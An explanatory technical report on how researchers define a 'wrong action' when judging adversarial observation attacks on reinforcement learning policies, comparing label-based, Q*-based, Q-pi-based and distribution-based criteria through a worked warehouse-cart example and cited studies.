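# Defining wrong actions in adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning policies

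## Policies, values and perturbed observations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a policy by trial and error, from numerical rewards. A policy is a rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what the system observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. Such policies play video games, control robots and drive vehicles. An adversarial attack on a policy is a deliberate change to its observations, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the policy act badly. To judge whether an attack has succeeded, researchers have to decide which actions count as wrong. The attack methods came from image classification, where every picture has a correct label, but a position in a game or on a road often has no single correct action, so researchers have used several definitions of a wrong one.

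### Adversarial examples in image classification

An image classifier takes a picture x and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. Its answer, C(x), is the label with the highest probability. The picture also has a true label, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) write as C*(x) in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first showed that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a deep network misclassify it. They found such changes by searching for the one that most increased the network's error. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different pictures, misclassify the picture. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

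In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for a picture x′ close to x that the classifier labels incorrectly, so that C(x′) ≠ C*(x). In a targeted attack, the attacker first chooses a wrong label t, then looks for a picture x′ close to x with C(x′) = t. If the picture shows a panda, an untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier outputs any label other than "panda", while an attack with the target "gibbon" succeeds only if it outputs "gibbon". The untargeted goal is easier because, as Carlini and Wagner point out, an attacker can reach it by running a targeted attack for each wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original. The most common measure of closeness is the L∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. Others are the Euclidean distance (L2) and the number of altered pixels (L0).

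The simplest way to find x′ is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss on which the network was trained, where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the true label. The loss is high when the network gives y a low probability. Its gradient with respect to x gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε:

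x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

That is the untargeted step, away from the true label. For a targeted attack one puts the chosen label t where y stood and reverses the sign, so that the step lowers the loss for t:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, t))

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a small step can have such a large effect. The model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, and each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by ε·m·n. This shift grows with n, even though no single input changes by more than ε. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 inputs. If the weights averaged 0.01 (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), an ε of 0.007 would move the output by more than 10. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue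 that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work. With ε = 0.007, the method changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image network, on a photograph of a panda. On handwritten digits, with a much larger ε of 0.25, it raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%. The stronger network gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6%.

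Later attacks take many smaller steps and bring the picture back within the permitted distance after each one. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still lists the mitigation of adversarial examples as an open difficulty in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports the vulnerability stated in its title. The true label, y in the untargeted formula, matters for what follows because the attacker uses it twice, to compute the step and to judge whether it worked.

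### Markov decision processes and action values

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition probability p(s′ | s, a) that this action leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A deterministic policy π picks one action in each state, while a stochastic policy samples each action a with probability π(a | s).

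The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Whether an action is a mistake can depend on the discount factor γ, which the designer of the task chooses. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives a toy example in which a row of three cells has an exit at either end, and the only reward is 1 for leaving by the lower exit. The agent starts in the middle cell. With γ = 1, going up first and turning round later is worth as much as going straight down, since the reward arrives in both cases. With γ = 0.9, going straight down is worth 0.9 and the detour is worth 0.729. With γ = 0, both are worth nothing because the reward is more than one step away.

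Numbers like 0.9 and 0.729 are action values, or Q-values: the expected return from taking an action in a state and then following a stated policy. If the policy that takes over is an optimal one, the value is Q*. It satisfies an equation that Richard Bellman's name is attached to:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards. But a trained policy does not always act optimally. Q-pi is the expected return from taking an action and then following the victim, which is the policy under attack. For a deterministic victim, the equation for Q-pi is the same except that it uses the victim's action in s′ instead of the maximizing one.

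The same mistake can have a different value under the optimal action-value function, Q*, than under the action-value function of a particular policy. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which an agent can abstain for no reward, or eat cake for a reward of 1 and a 50% chance of entering a bad state permanently. Abstaining is optimal and has a value of 0. With γ = 0.9 and a suitable value for the bad state, Q* for eating is −0.1, which is the value of eating once and abstaining from then on. For a policy that eats at every opportunity, the value of eating is about −0.18. The first slice has the same reward and risk in both cases, so the difference comes from what the agent does afterwards.

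The optimal action set of a state contains all the actions that share the highest Q* there. An MDP may have several optimal policies, as Murphy notes, but they all have the same values, so the set is uniquely determined once the rewards and γ are fixed. Often it has a single member. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that states with more than one optimal action are nearly absent from most complex environments. Their claim concerns exact ties, not how many states have a second action that is only slightly worse, and an attacker would gain little by inducing such an action.

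We therefore also need a measure of how much the choice of action matters. This report uses the value gap, which is the difference in value between the best and worst actions in a state, measured by Q* unless another value function is named. Bellemare and colleagues use the similar term "action gap" for the difference between the best and second-best actions. When a state has two similarly good actions and a terrible one, the action gap is small or zero but the value gap is large.

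In any sizable task, nobody knows Q*. Researchers use learned estimates instead, and errors in those estimates carry over to any judgment based on them.

### The observation attack

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to use adversarial examples against trained policies. They tested policies trained with three algorithms on four Atari games, altering each screen image just before the policy received it and leaving the game itself unchanged. In many cases, the policy's score fell by half or more when each pixel changed by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change so small that it disappears when the image is rounded to 8-bit colour. In Pong, another version of the attack changed a few pixels by a large amount, drawing a false ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball.

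Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this setting its standard form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. It is an ordinary MDP with one addition, a perturbation set B(s) for every state s, which contains the observations that the attacker may show when the environment is in s. The attacker's rule is ν (the Greek letter nu), and ν(s) is the observation it selects from B(s). A single step then runs as follows:

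1. The environment is in the true state s, and the attacker knows it.
2. The attacker shows the policy ν(s), some member of B(s).
3. The policy, which receives ν(s) and not s, selects an action a with probability π(a | ν(s)).
4. The environment pays the reward for a in s, and moves to the next state with probability p(s′ | s, a).

The fourth step uses the true state throughout. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS reading. The route may be good from the position the GPS reports, but the car drives it from its true position and may hit a wall.

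B(s) must be limited, because the problem would be trivial if the attacker could show anything. Where states are lists of continuous numbers, B(s) is commonly a ball containing all observations within an L∞ distance ε of s. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses such a ball for continuous tasks and the neighbouring cells for a grid. The ball is used for convenience, and an attacker with other means, such as an image generator that redraws the scene, may produce observations outside it.

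Two older models resemble the perturbed-observation setting but do not fit it. In a partially observable MDP, the agent also lacks the true state, but its observations come with fixed probabilities, like sensor noise. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, point out that when an attacker perturbs the observations, these probabilities depend on the attacker's strategy, and they model the problem as a zero-sum game between attacker and agent. In a robust MDP, the opponent changes the transitions, as when a robot's parts turn out heavier than in training, but the policy still observes the true state.

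Because the attacker changes only the observation and not the rewards or dynamics, Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that any loss comes from the agent choosing a poor action. We can therefore ask whether each action was wrong by looking at its value in the true state s, which is Q*(s, π(ν(s))) for a deterministic policy. The agent chooses the action from the perturbed observation ν(s), but the reward and next state depend on s.

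### A cart with three actions

An invented example will make the definitions easier to compare. A cart drives through a warehouse and at each step can go left, straight or right. A completed run earns 10, a crash ends the run with 0, a needless swerve costs 0.1, and there is no discounting. Three states are enough:

| True state | Q* left | Q* straight | Q* right | Optimal action set | Value gap |
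|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 9.9 | 10 | 9.9 | straight | 0.1 |
| Obstacle ahead | 10 | 0 | 10 | left, right | 10 |
| Crash unavoidable | 0 | 0 | 0 | all three | 0 |

A competent driver can pass the obstacle on either side. Because these two actions tie for best, the action gap of Bellemare and colleagues would be zero there, even though the third action wrecks the cart.

The victim is a trained policy that goes straight on open floor and left at the obstacle. It drives well on clean observations. However, it has rarely been in the right-hand passage and completes only three in ten runs from there. Its own action values at the obstacle are therefore 10 for left, 0 for straight and 3 for right, whereas Q* for right is 10.

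An attacker might interfere for one step while the obstacle is ahead. If B(s) contains an image on which the victim goes straight, as it would on open floor, the attacker can show that image and make the cart hit the obstacle. The run is then worth 0, although going straight on open floor is worth 10. If the attacker instead shows an image on which the victim goes right, the action loses no value under Q*, since an optimal driver would still finish the run, but it loses 7 under Q-pi, since the victim will be driving in the right-hand passage. Both figures assume clean observations from the next step on. If the attacker waits until the crash is unavoidable, every image in B(s) leads to a value of 0.

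## Why a state has no single correct action

To attack a policy in the way one attacks an image classifier, one would need an action for every state that could take the place of the true label. The argument that no such action exists in general runs as follows:

1. A picture has a label that does not depend on the classifier. A photograph of a panda shows a panda whatever the network outputs.
2. An attack on a classifier therefore succeeds when the output differs from the label, and any wrong label will do.
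3. An agent in reinforcement learning receives rewards for what it does. Nobody tells it which action was right.
4. Those rewards often fail to single out one action in a state.
5. So an attack that induces "some other action" has not necessarily succeeded, and no one action is the obvious target.

Soon after Huang and colleagues applied the classifier method to every frame of a game, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) noted in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that each image has a true class, whereas an agent "is never told which actions to take" during learning. They proposed measuring an attack by how much reward it takes away, and looking for the action that loses the most reward rather than any non-optimal action. In their Pong example, a small perturbation at step 84, when the ball is about to arrive, makes the paddle go down instead of up and miss.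 A perturbation at step 25, when the ball is far away, has no effect on the reward.

Lin and colleagues base the contrast on what the agent is told, as does *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field. But a state may have a single correct action even if the agent is never told what it is. The argument therefore depends on the fourth step, that rewards often don't narrow the choice to one action. There are several quite different reasons to believe this.

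### Ties

A warehouse cart with an obstacle ahead can go left or right. Both actions have a value of 10, so neither is the single correct action.

Actions often have exactly the same value when a task offers several ways of doing the same thing. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks in which several actions produce the same transition. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation*, use a maze in which the agent has a ring of actuators, each on or off, and moves in the summed direction of those that are on. With four actuators there are sixteen actions but only nine movements, because opposite actuators cancel out. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, so actions that produce the same movement have the same value. Similarly, an agent playing Pong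 can move the paddle with or without pressing the fire button. The button does nothing while the ball is in play, so an attack that only adds the button press changes the action without affecting the game.

In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) reasoned from Bellman's principle of optimality that if a perturbation changes the selected action, the rest of the episode must earn less than the optimal reward. They therefore replaced the goal of minimizing reward with the simpler one of changing the action. The inference fails when the new action is as good as the old one. It also fails when the old action was not optimal, because the change may then be an improvement. For example, the cart's victim fails in most runs from the right-hand passage, so it must be choosing badly somewhere in that passage, and a perturbed image could by chance lead it to a better action.

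In a discounted problem, an agent can in fact switch among optimal actions as often as it likes and lose nothing. Write V*(s) for the highest Q* value in state s. For any action a in the optimal action set, Bellman's equation gives

V*(s) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V*(s′)]

If the agent again takes an optimal action in s′, the same equation holds there, and one can substitute it for V*(s′). Repeating this for n steps gives

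V*(s₀) = E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹·rₙ₋₁] + γⁿ · E[V*(sₙ)]

When rewards are bounded, V* is bounded too, and γⁿ shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the last term vanishes and the agent's expected return equals V*(s₀). This holds however the agent breaks ties, whether at random, by habit, or because an attacker has altered its observations. As long as every induced action is optimal in the true state, the attacker has not reduced the agent's expected return, and the agent has made no error by the standard of Q*.

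The discounting is needed because without it an agent can take an optimal action at every step and never collect the reward. In the row of three cells described earlier, with γ = 1, going up and going down from the middle cell are both worth 1. An agent that always goes up from the middle cell and back down from the upper one therefore acts optimally each time, but it never reaches the exit that gives the reward, and the leftover term stays at 1. The cart's task has no discounting either, but its runs end, and no value is left to collect after that.

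### Near-ties

Suppose the cart can stand anywhere across the width of the aisle, and loses a little reward for each extra centimetre of detour. Passing the obstacle on the left is best near the left wall, and passing on the right is best near the right wall. If the values of the two actions change continuously with the cart's position, they must be equal somewhere in between. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, in general, at least two actions tie at every boundary between regions with different optimal actions. Exact ties may still fill no volume, as a line fills no area, so Li and colleagues can be right that an agent in a complex environment rarely lands on one. But an agent can easily land in the band of states around each boundary, where the best two actions differ by very little.

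On open floor, a needless swerve lowers the agent's return by only 0.1 out of 10. If an attacker induces one swerve, the agent misses the only optimal action, but few people would call the run a failure.

Accepting all nearly optimal actions is different from accepting only exactly tied ones, because small losses add up. If the attacker makes the cart swerve a hundred times on a long stretch of open floor, the total loss is 10, the same as from a crash, even though each swerve was only 1% worse than the best action.

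Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, met this difficulty when designing a system that offers a doctor several treatments instead of one. The obvious rule is to offer every action with

Q*(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) · V*(s)

where ζ is the fraction of value one is willing to give up. They point out that this rule does not keep the total loss within ζ. Q* gives an action's value when all later actions are optimal, whereas the doctor may pick a slightly worse treatment again at the next step, and the next. Their method instead computes each action's value on the supposition that every later choice is the worst one on offer. They also prefer a fraction to a fixed amount, since a loss that a fairly healthy patient can absorb may be devastating for a very sick one. The same holds for anyone who wants to set a threshold for a "wrong" action in an attack: a threshold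 on single actions does not limit the damage over an episode, and the same number can be trivial in one state and grave in another.

### Errors that can be repaired and states that cannot be saved

Unlike a classifier, whose answer is final, an agent can often act again. If the cart enters the wrong aisle, it can usually turn round after a short delay. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this fact to choose the attacker's goal. In environments where very different policies all perform well, one non-optimal action limits the outcome only slightly, because the agent still has a good way to continue. A policy that misses the optimal action in some states can therefore still perform well overall.

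There are also states where the choice of action makes no difference. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schott, Hajri and Lamprier, 2021) counts an attack on an agent with discrete actions as successful if the agent changes its decision, but acknowledges that the agent may then be in a safe state "where any action is acceptable". The choice also makes no difference when the cart cannot avoid crashing. All three actions are then optimal, so their value gives no basis for judging whether an attack succeeded or failed.

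In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for positions in the board game Go where adding one or two pointless stones would make a strong program play a losing move. When attacking the choice of move, they skipped positions in which the program was already losing, because there is "no correct answer to attack". Similarly, anyone who tests a policy by looking for crashes must decide whether any other policy could have avoided them.

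### Random choices, continuous controls and competing goals

Some policies are deliberately random. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which Baram and colleagues take as their starting point, trains an agent to earn a high return while keeping its choices varied. A cart trained this way might pass the obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. If someone samples one action on the clean image and one on the attacked image, the two will differ in half of all trials even when the attacker has changed nothing. Comparing the action probabilities avoids that problem, but a larger change in probabilities isn't necessarily more harmful. A perturbation that shifts the odds between left and right from 50:50 to 90:10 doesn't reduce the expected value under Q*, while the much smaller change of raising the probability of going straight from 0 to 10% reduces it by 1.

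With continuous actions, checking whether an attack changed the action reveals little about whether it succeeded. A policy that outputs a steering angle will turn 12.1 degrees instead of 12 after almost any change to its input, so almost every perturbation would count as a success. Requiring a change of at least five degrees would not reliably identify harmful actions, because the same five degrees may be harmless on open floor and cause a crash beside a wall. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) deals with a different attack, in which an adversary changes the action directly by adding a bounded amount to it. The adversary tries to minimize the agent's expected discounted return, so harm is measured by the loss of return rather than the size of the change.

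Which action is best also depends on how the designer defines the reward. Suppose going left past the obstacle saves a few seconds, while going right keeps the cart farther from people. The better action depends on how much weight the designer gives to time and to distance, and two reasonable designers may disagree. Often the reward leaves out a goal altogether. Tang and colleagues tested their method on the treatment of sepsis, where a doctor decides every four hours how much fluid and how much of a drug that raises blood pressure to give, from 25 combinations. Researchers commonly use survival as the reward in such tasks because it is clear and easy to measure. Two doses may then have nearly equal values even if one has severe side effects or a patient would refuse it. An attack that shifts the recommendation to the harsher dose would look harmless when judged by those values.

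### Q* as a ground truth

A serious objection is that reinforcement learning does have a ground truth, the optimal action-value function Q*. Once a designer has fixed the rewards and the discount factor, Q* ranks every action in every state, regardless of what information was provided in training. It doesn't depend on the policy, just as the panda label doesn't depend on the classifier. On this view, a wrong action is any action outside the optimal action set.

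Much of this is right, and in some states it is all one needs. When the ball is about to pass the paddle and only one movement will reach it, that movement is the correct action in any ordinary sense. Li and colleagues build a definition on the same idea. They call a state vulnerable if the perturbation set contains an observation on which the policy picks an action with less than the highest Q* value in the true state. In symbols, there is an s_ν in B(s) with

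Q*(s, π(s_ν)) < max over a of Q*(s, a)

This definition handles exact ties, since changing the cart's action from left to right at the obstacle does not count as wrong. But it uses Q* only to divide actions into optimal and non-optimal, so it treats the needless swerve and the crash alike. It also includes states where the policy chooses badly without any attack, because B(s) normally contains the clean observation too. Q* gives a set of best actions and the size of the loss for each of the others. Reducing this to a single label requires choosing one of the tied actions and discarding the sizes of the losses.

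The size of a mistake matters even when the correct move is known exactly. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017) studies a family of games in which an attacker repeatedly splits its pieces into two sets and a defender destroys one of them. A known formula gives the set the defender should destroy. A network trained on examples of the correct move matched the formula more often than one trained by reinforcement learning. It was still the worse player, because it made far more of the mistakes that lose the game, such as destroying a weak set and sparing a strong one, particularly in the harder versions.

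Q* is also hard to find. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, too many to solve one by one, and Go has far more. Because Go has no chance and its rules are fully known, every position has a fixed outcome under perfect play, but nobody can compute it. Lan and colleagues instead used the program KataGo, with 800 simulated lines of play per move, as what they call the examiner. They counted a move on the altered board as wrong if the examiner's estimate of the winning chance fell by a set amount, for instance 0.5, and the attacked program's move on the original board had been sound. They chose this criterion because "there is more than one best action for a state", so a changed move is not necessarily a bad one. With up to two added stones, they found a wrong move in 92% of games when KataGo's network played without search. The added stones could also mislead the examiner, which was a neural network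 too, so they gave it the move from the original board as a hint.

Most attackers have no such examiner and rely on values that the victim has learned. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, assume that training has brought these values close to Q*, but acknowledge that nobody has proved this for neural networks in general. If no estimate is off by more than δ, the estimates rank two actions correctly when their true values differ by more than 2δ, but may misrank them when the values are closer, as they are in the bands around decision boundaries. Closeness on average guarantees much less. Li and colleagues constructed a task in which an estimate can be arbitrarily close to Q* on average, and its policy non-optimal in very few states, while almost every state is still vulnerable. The errors lie in tiny regions that an ordinary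 test would miss but an attacker can search for.

Even a perfect Q* would not show how the victim acts after the action being judged. An attacker who sends the cart into the right-hand passage lowers its expected return by 7 without inducing any action that Q* counts as an error. This is consistent with the result about switching among optimal actions, which requires that the later actions also be optimal. Q* is the right measure for judging whether the single action was defensible, while Q-pi is the right one for finding how much return this particular cart lost to the attack, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same step.

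### Ambiguous labels in classification

A critic could also object that an image does not always have one correct label. A photograph may show both a dog and a ball, and two careful people may label a hastily written 4 differently because it can look like a 9. Some mistakes are also worse than others, since confusing two breeds of dog matters less than taking a pedestrian for a shadow. So the single true label is partly a convention of the datasets, and the two fields differ less than the numbered argument implies.

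Researchers who study classifiers can fix this fairly easily, though, by accepting several labels for one image or assigning a penalty to each type of misclassification. They can then score each image separately, because the classifier's answer on one image doesn't affect which image comes next. The same fix doesn't work for actions, because each action affects the states that follow. If every nearly optimal action counts as correct, the cart can make a series of swerves that each look harmless but together lose the whole run's reward. If turning right at the obstacle carries a penalty instead, the size of that penalty depends on which policy controls the cart afterwards. An attacker can also choose actions that are harmless individually but together lead the agent to a state the attacker wants.

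A classifier may be part of a larger system, such as a car that reads traffic signs, and its errors then have consequences over time. Weighing those consequences requires judging the car's driving, which is again the problem of judging a policy.

### Expert actions as labels

People might be able to provide the labels that rewards do not. A skilled driver could say what to do in each of the cart's states, and an attack would succeed whenever the cart did something else. Researchers already train policies from expert demonstrations, a method called imitation learning. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mentions this method as the exception to the general rule that states don't come with labelled correct actions. For a helicopter, it is impractical to write down the correct power for each rotor in every configuration of its sensors, but one can record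 an expert flying.

An expert's action shows one good way of acting, but it doesn't show that other actions are bad. If the driver happens to pass obstacles on the left, a cart that passes on the right is counted as wrong simply because it differs from the driver. Asking several drivers helps only if there are enough of them to cover all the good options. Experts also choose an action on the assumption that they will choose the later ones too. A driver who is comfortable in the right-hand passage may recommend it to a cart that will crash there seven times in ten.

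Recorded demonstrations also lack examples of the states where an attack makes them most necessary. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies an agent that can consult a mentor, and contrasts two ways of modelling this setting. In one, an adversary supplies each new state regardless of what the agent did, so the agent and mentor face the same states and one can compare their actions step by step. In the other, a Markov decision process, the agent's own actions help determine its next state, so the agent and mentor soon reach different states. After a successful attack, the cart may be sideways between two shelves, a position no competent driver has ever been in. A mentor available at that moment can still give advice, but a recording contains no action for that position to compare with the agent's.

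Finally, the policy may be better at the task than the expert judging it. Lan and colleagues showed three amateur Go players a random sample of 100 successful attacks, each with the move the program had preferred before the attack. The players recognized every losing move by programs that used a network alone. When the programs also searched ahead, the players could confirm only 70% of the moves as wrong. The stronger examiner program had rated the rest as losing too, but those errors were too subtle for the players.

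Experts tend to be more reliable when asked which actions to rule out. Almost all drivers would agree that the cart must not go straight at the obstacle, even if they disagree about whether to steer left or right.

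## Wrong as different from the agent's usual choice

The simplest substitute for a true label is the action that the victim itself picks on the clean observation. On this definition, an attack on a deterministic policy succeeds in state s if it causes an action change:

π(ν(s)) ≠ π(s)

To check whether an attack has changed the agent's usual choice, one runs the policy on the clean and altered observations and compares the two outputs. This requires no reward function, expert or estimate of Q*. The first attacks on trained policies used the agent's usual action as the label because the fast gradient sign method needs a label to compute a step.

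### The first attacks on game-playing policies

Huang and colleagues assumed that the victim performs well at its task, so that the action to which it gives the most weight is the optimal one. This was reasonable for the policies they attacked. They trained five for each combination of game and algorithm, and kept at most three, all with scores within 80% of the maximum at the end of training. Their attack on a single step runs as follows:

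1. The policy receives the last four screen images, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs a probability for each action.
2. The attacker takes the action with the highest probability as the label.
3. The loss is the cross-entropy between this label and the policy's output, which here is just −log π(label | x). It is low while the policy is confident in its usual choice.
4. The attacker computes the gradient of this loss and takes the untargeted step of the fast gradient sign method.

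The fourth step breaks down for a deep Q-network (DQN), which outputs an action value for each action and always takes the action with the highest one. A tiny change to the image almost never alters that choice, so the gradient is zero for almost every image. Huang and colleagues therefore turned the action values into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(b))

They used these probabilities only to compute the perturbation. During play, the DQN went on taking the action with the highest value.

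The cart shows where such a step tends to lead. Suppose its victim is a DQN that outputs 10 for left, 0 for straight and 3 for right at the obstacle. The softmax gives left a probability of 0.999, right 0.0009 and straight 0.00005. Working out the gradient of the loss gives

∇J = Σ over a ≠ left of π(a) · (∇Q(a) − ∇Q(left))

so each alternative affects the step in proportion to its probability, and right has about twenty times the weight of straight. Other things being equal, the attack pushes the victim towards its own second choice. If the victim's values are roughly correct, that is the least harmful of the alternatives.

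The attack still cut returns by half or more in many cases at ε = 0.001. Huang and colleagues tested it on policies trained with DQN, TRPO and A3C to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, averaging the undiscounted return over ten rollouts in each setting. The DQN policies were more susceptible than the stochastic policies produced by TRPO and A3C. Perturbations computed on one policy also lowered the return of others trained for the same game, though by less. In most games, this happened even when the second policy had been trained with a different algorithm.

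The paper also tests a limit on the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. At ε = 0.001, the attacker can turn about 28 of the 28,224 input values from black to white, and it chooses the pixels with the most influence. The false ball in Pong, mentioned earlier, was the best attack on a DQN under such a limit. For the same ε, attacks of this type reduced the return the most.

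Kos and Song (2017) independently arrived at the same loss in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, using an A3C policy for Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected their agent, whereas the gradient method succeeded with far smaller changes. The damage therefore came from the direction of the perturbation, not from the loss of image quality.

Both studies looked for perturbations that changed the agent's action, but judged the result by how much reward the agent lost. An attacker who interferes at every frame of a game can succeed even if only some of the changed actions affect the reward. Later work, such as that of Qu and colleagues, judged attacks by whether the action changed, and some researchers measure robustness by the share of steps at which it changes.

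### Action changes that help, harm or do nothing

Suppose that in one of its failures in the right-hand passage, the victim steers the cart into a crate on the left side, even on a clean image. Going straight would have been safe. The table compares the victim's action on the clean image with its action under attack, and gives the value lost by the change, measured by Q*.

| True state | Clean action | Action under attack | Counts as a success? | Value lost |
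|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | left | right | yes | 0 |
| Obstacle ahead | left | straight | yes | 10 |
| Open floor | straight | left | yes | 0.1 |
| Crash unavoidable | straight | left | yes | 0 |
| Crate on the left | left | straight | yes | −10 |

An attacker who only wants to change the action has no reason to prefer the crash at the obstacle to the harmless detour on the right. At the crate, the perturbation saves the cart, but the definition still counts it as a successful attack. If the victim still steered into the crate for every image in B(s), the definition would count the attack as a failure and the victim as robust in that state.

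Corrections like this are rare when the victim is as good as the ones Huang and colleagues selected. They become common when the victim is half-trained or in an unfamiliar part of the environment, where a successful attack often takes it.

Ignoring changes between actions with the same effect partly repairs the definition. Kos and Song checked Pong's six actions by hand and found only three effects: up, down and nothing. They then mapped which action the policy chose on images close to one particular frame. The map was a patchwork of small regions, even after they merged the duplicate actions, so many of the changes between nearby images were real changes of movement. But merging duplicates does not help at the obstacle, because left and right have different effects and are equally good.

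Another refinement is to record which action replaced which. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) reports, for every pair of actions a and b, the fraction of states in which the agent would have taken a but took b because of the perturbation. In some games, the same direction of change in the image pushed the policy towards a single action from many different states. These fractions separate left-to-right changes from left-to-straight ones. However, each fraction combines all states in which the same change occurred, so for the cart, the left-to-straight fraction would include both the crash into the obstacle and the rescue from the crate.

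### The smallest perturbation that changes the action

Instead of fixing ε and asking whether the action changes, one can ask how small a perturbation suffices. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, adapts Carlini and Wagner's attack on classifiers in this way:

minimize ‖s_adv − s‖ subject to argmax_a Q(s_adv, a) ≠ argmax_a Q(s, a)

Here Q is the victim's own network, and s_adv must also lie within a fixed distance of s. In the Atari games Road Runner, Bank Heist and Freeway, Korkmaz found perturbations of less than 1/255 per pixel that changed the top action, even for policies trained to resist such attacks. The perturbations formed smoother patterns for policies with this training than for ordinary ones.

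A small minimum distance means that the observation lies close to a boundary between two of the victim's actions. It does not tell us what crossing the boundary costs, and there is reason to expect the nearest boundaries to be cheap ones. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* proves that a slight shift in the optimal action values can change the best action only in states with a small action gap. The theorem is about changes in values, not observations, but similar reasoning applies to a victim that takes the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose a perturbation moves each of its outputs by at most δ, and its choice changes from a to b. Then b has overtaken a, and since the difference between the two outputs can have moved by at most 2δ,

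Q(s, b) ≥ Q(s, a) − 2δ

By the victim's estimates on clean input, the new action is worth at most 2δ less than the usual one. To make the cart go straight at the obstacle, the attacker has to shift the outputs for left and straight by 10 relative to each other. Making it go right takes a shift of 7, and making it swerve on open floor takes perhaps 0.1.

A search for the smallest perturbation will thus tend to find the swerve before it finds the crash. It may not always do so, because δ measures change in the network's outputs rather than in the pixels. A small change to the pixels may move the outputs a lot in one state, while a larger change barely moves them in another. The network's estimates may also be wrong.

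### Comparing whole action distributions

For policies with random or continuous actions, researchers compare the whole distributions from which the policy draws its actions. The maximal action difference attack of Zhang and colleagues searches the perturbation set for the observation ŝ on which the victim's action distribution differs most from the clean one:

maximize KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ) ) over ŝ in B(s)

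KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Many policies for robots output a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ that doesn't depend on the state. For a single control such as a steering angle, the divergence is then

KL = (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))² / (2σ²)

If the mean moves from 12 to 16 degrees, the divergence is 2 when σ is 2 degrees and 0.5 when σ is 4 degrees. The attack therefore maximizes the shift in the average action relative to the policy's randomness, whether the cart is next to a wall or on open floor.

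The divergence is at its minimum of zero when ŝ = s, so its gradient there is also zero and the one-step method has no direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the gradient steps to move away from this starting point. They wanted an attack that doesn't need a critic (a learned network that estimates values), because a poor critic can send the attacker in the wrong direction and make a weak policy look robust.

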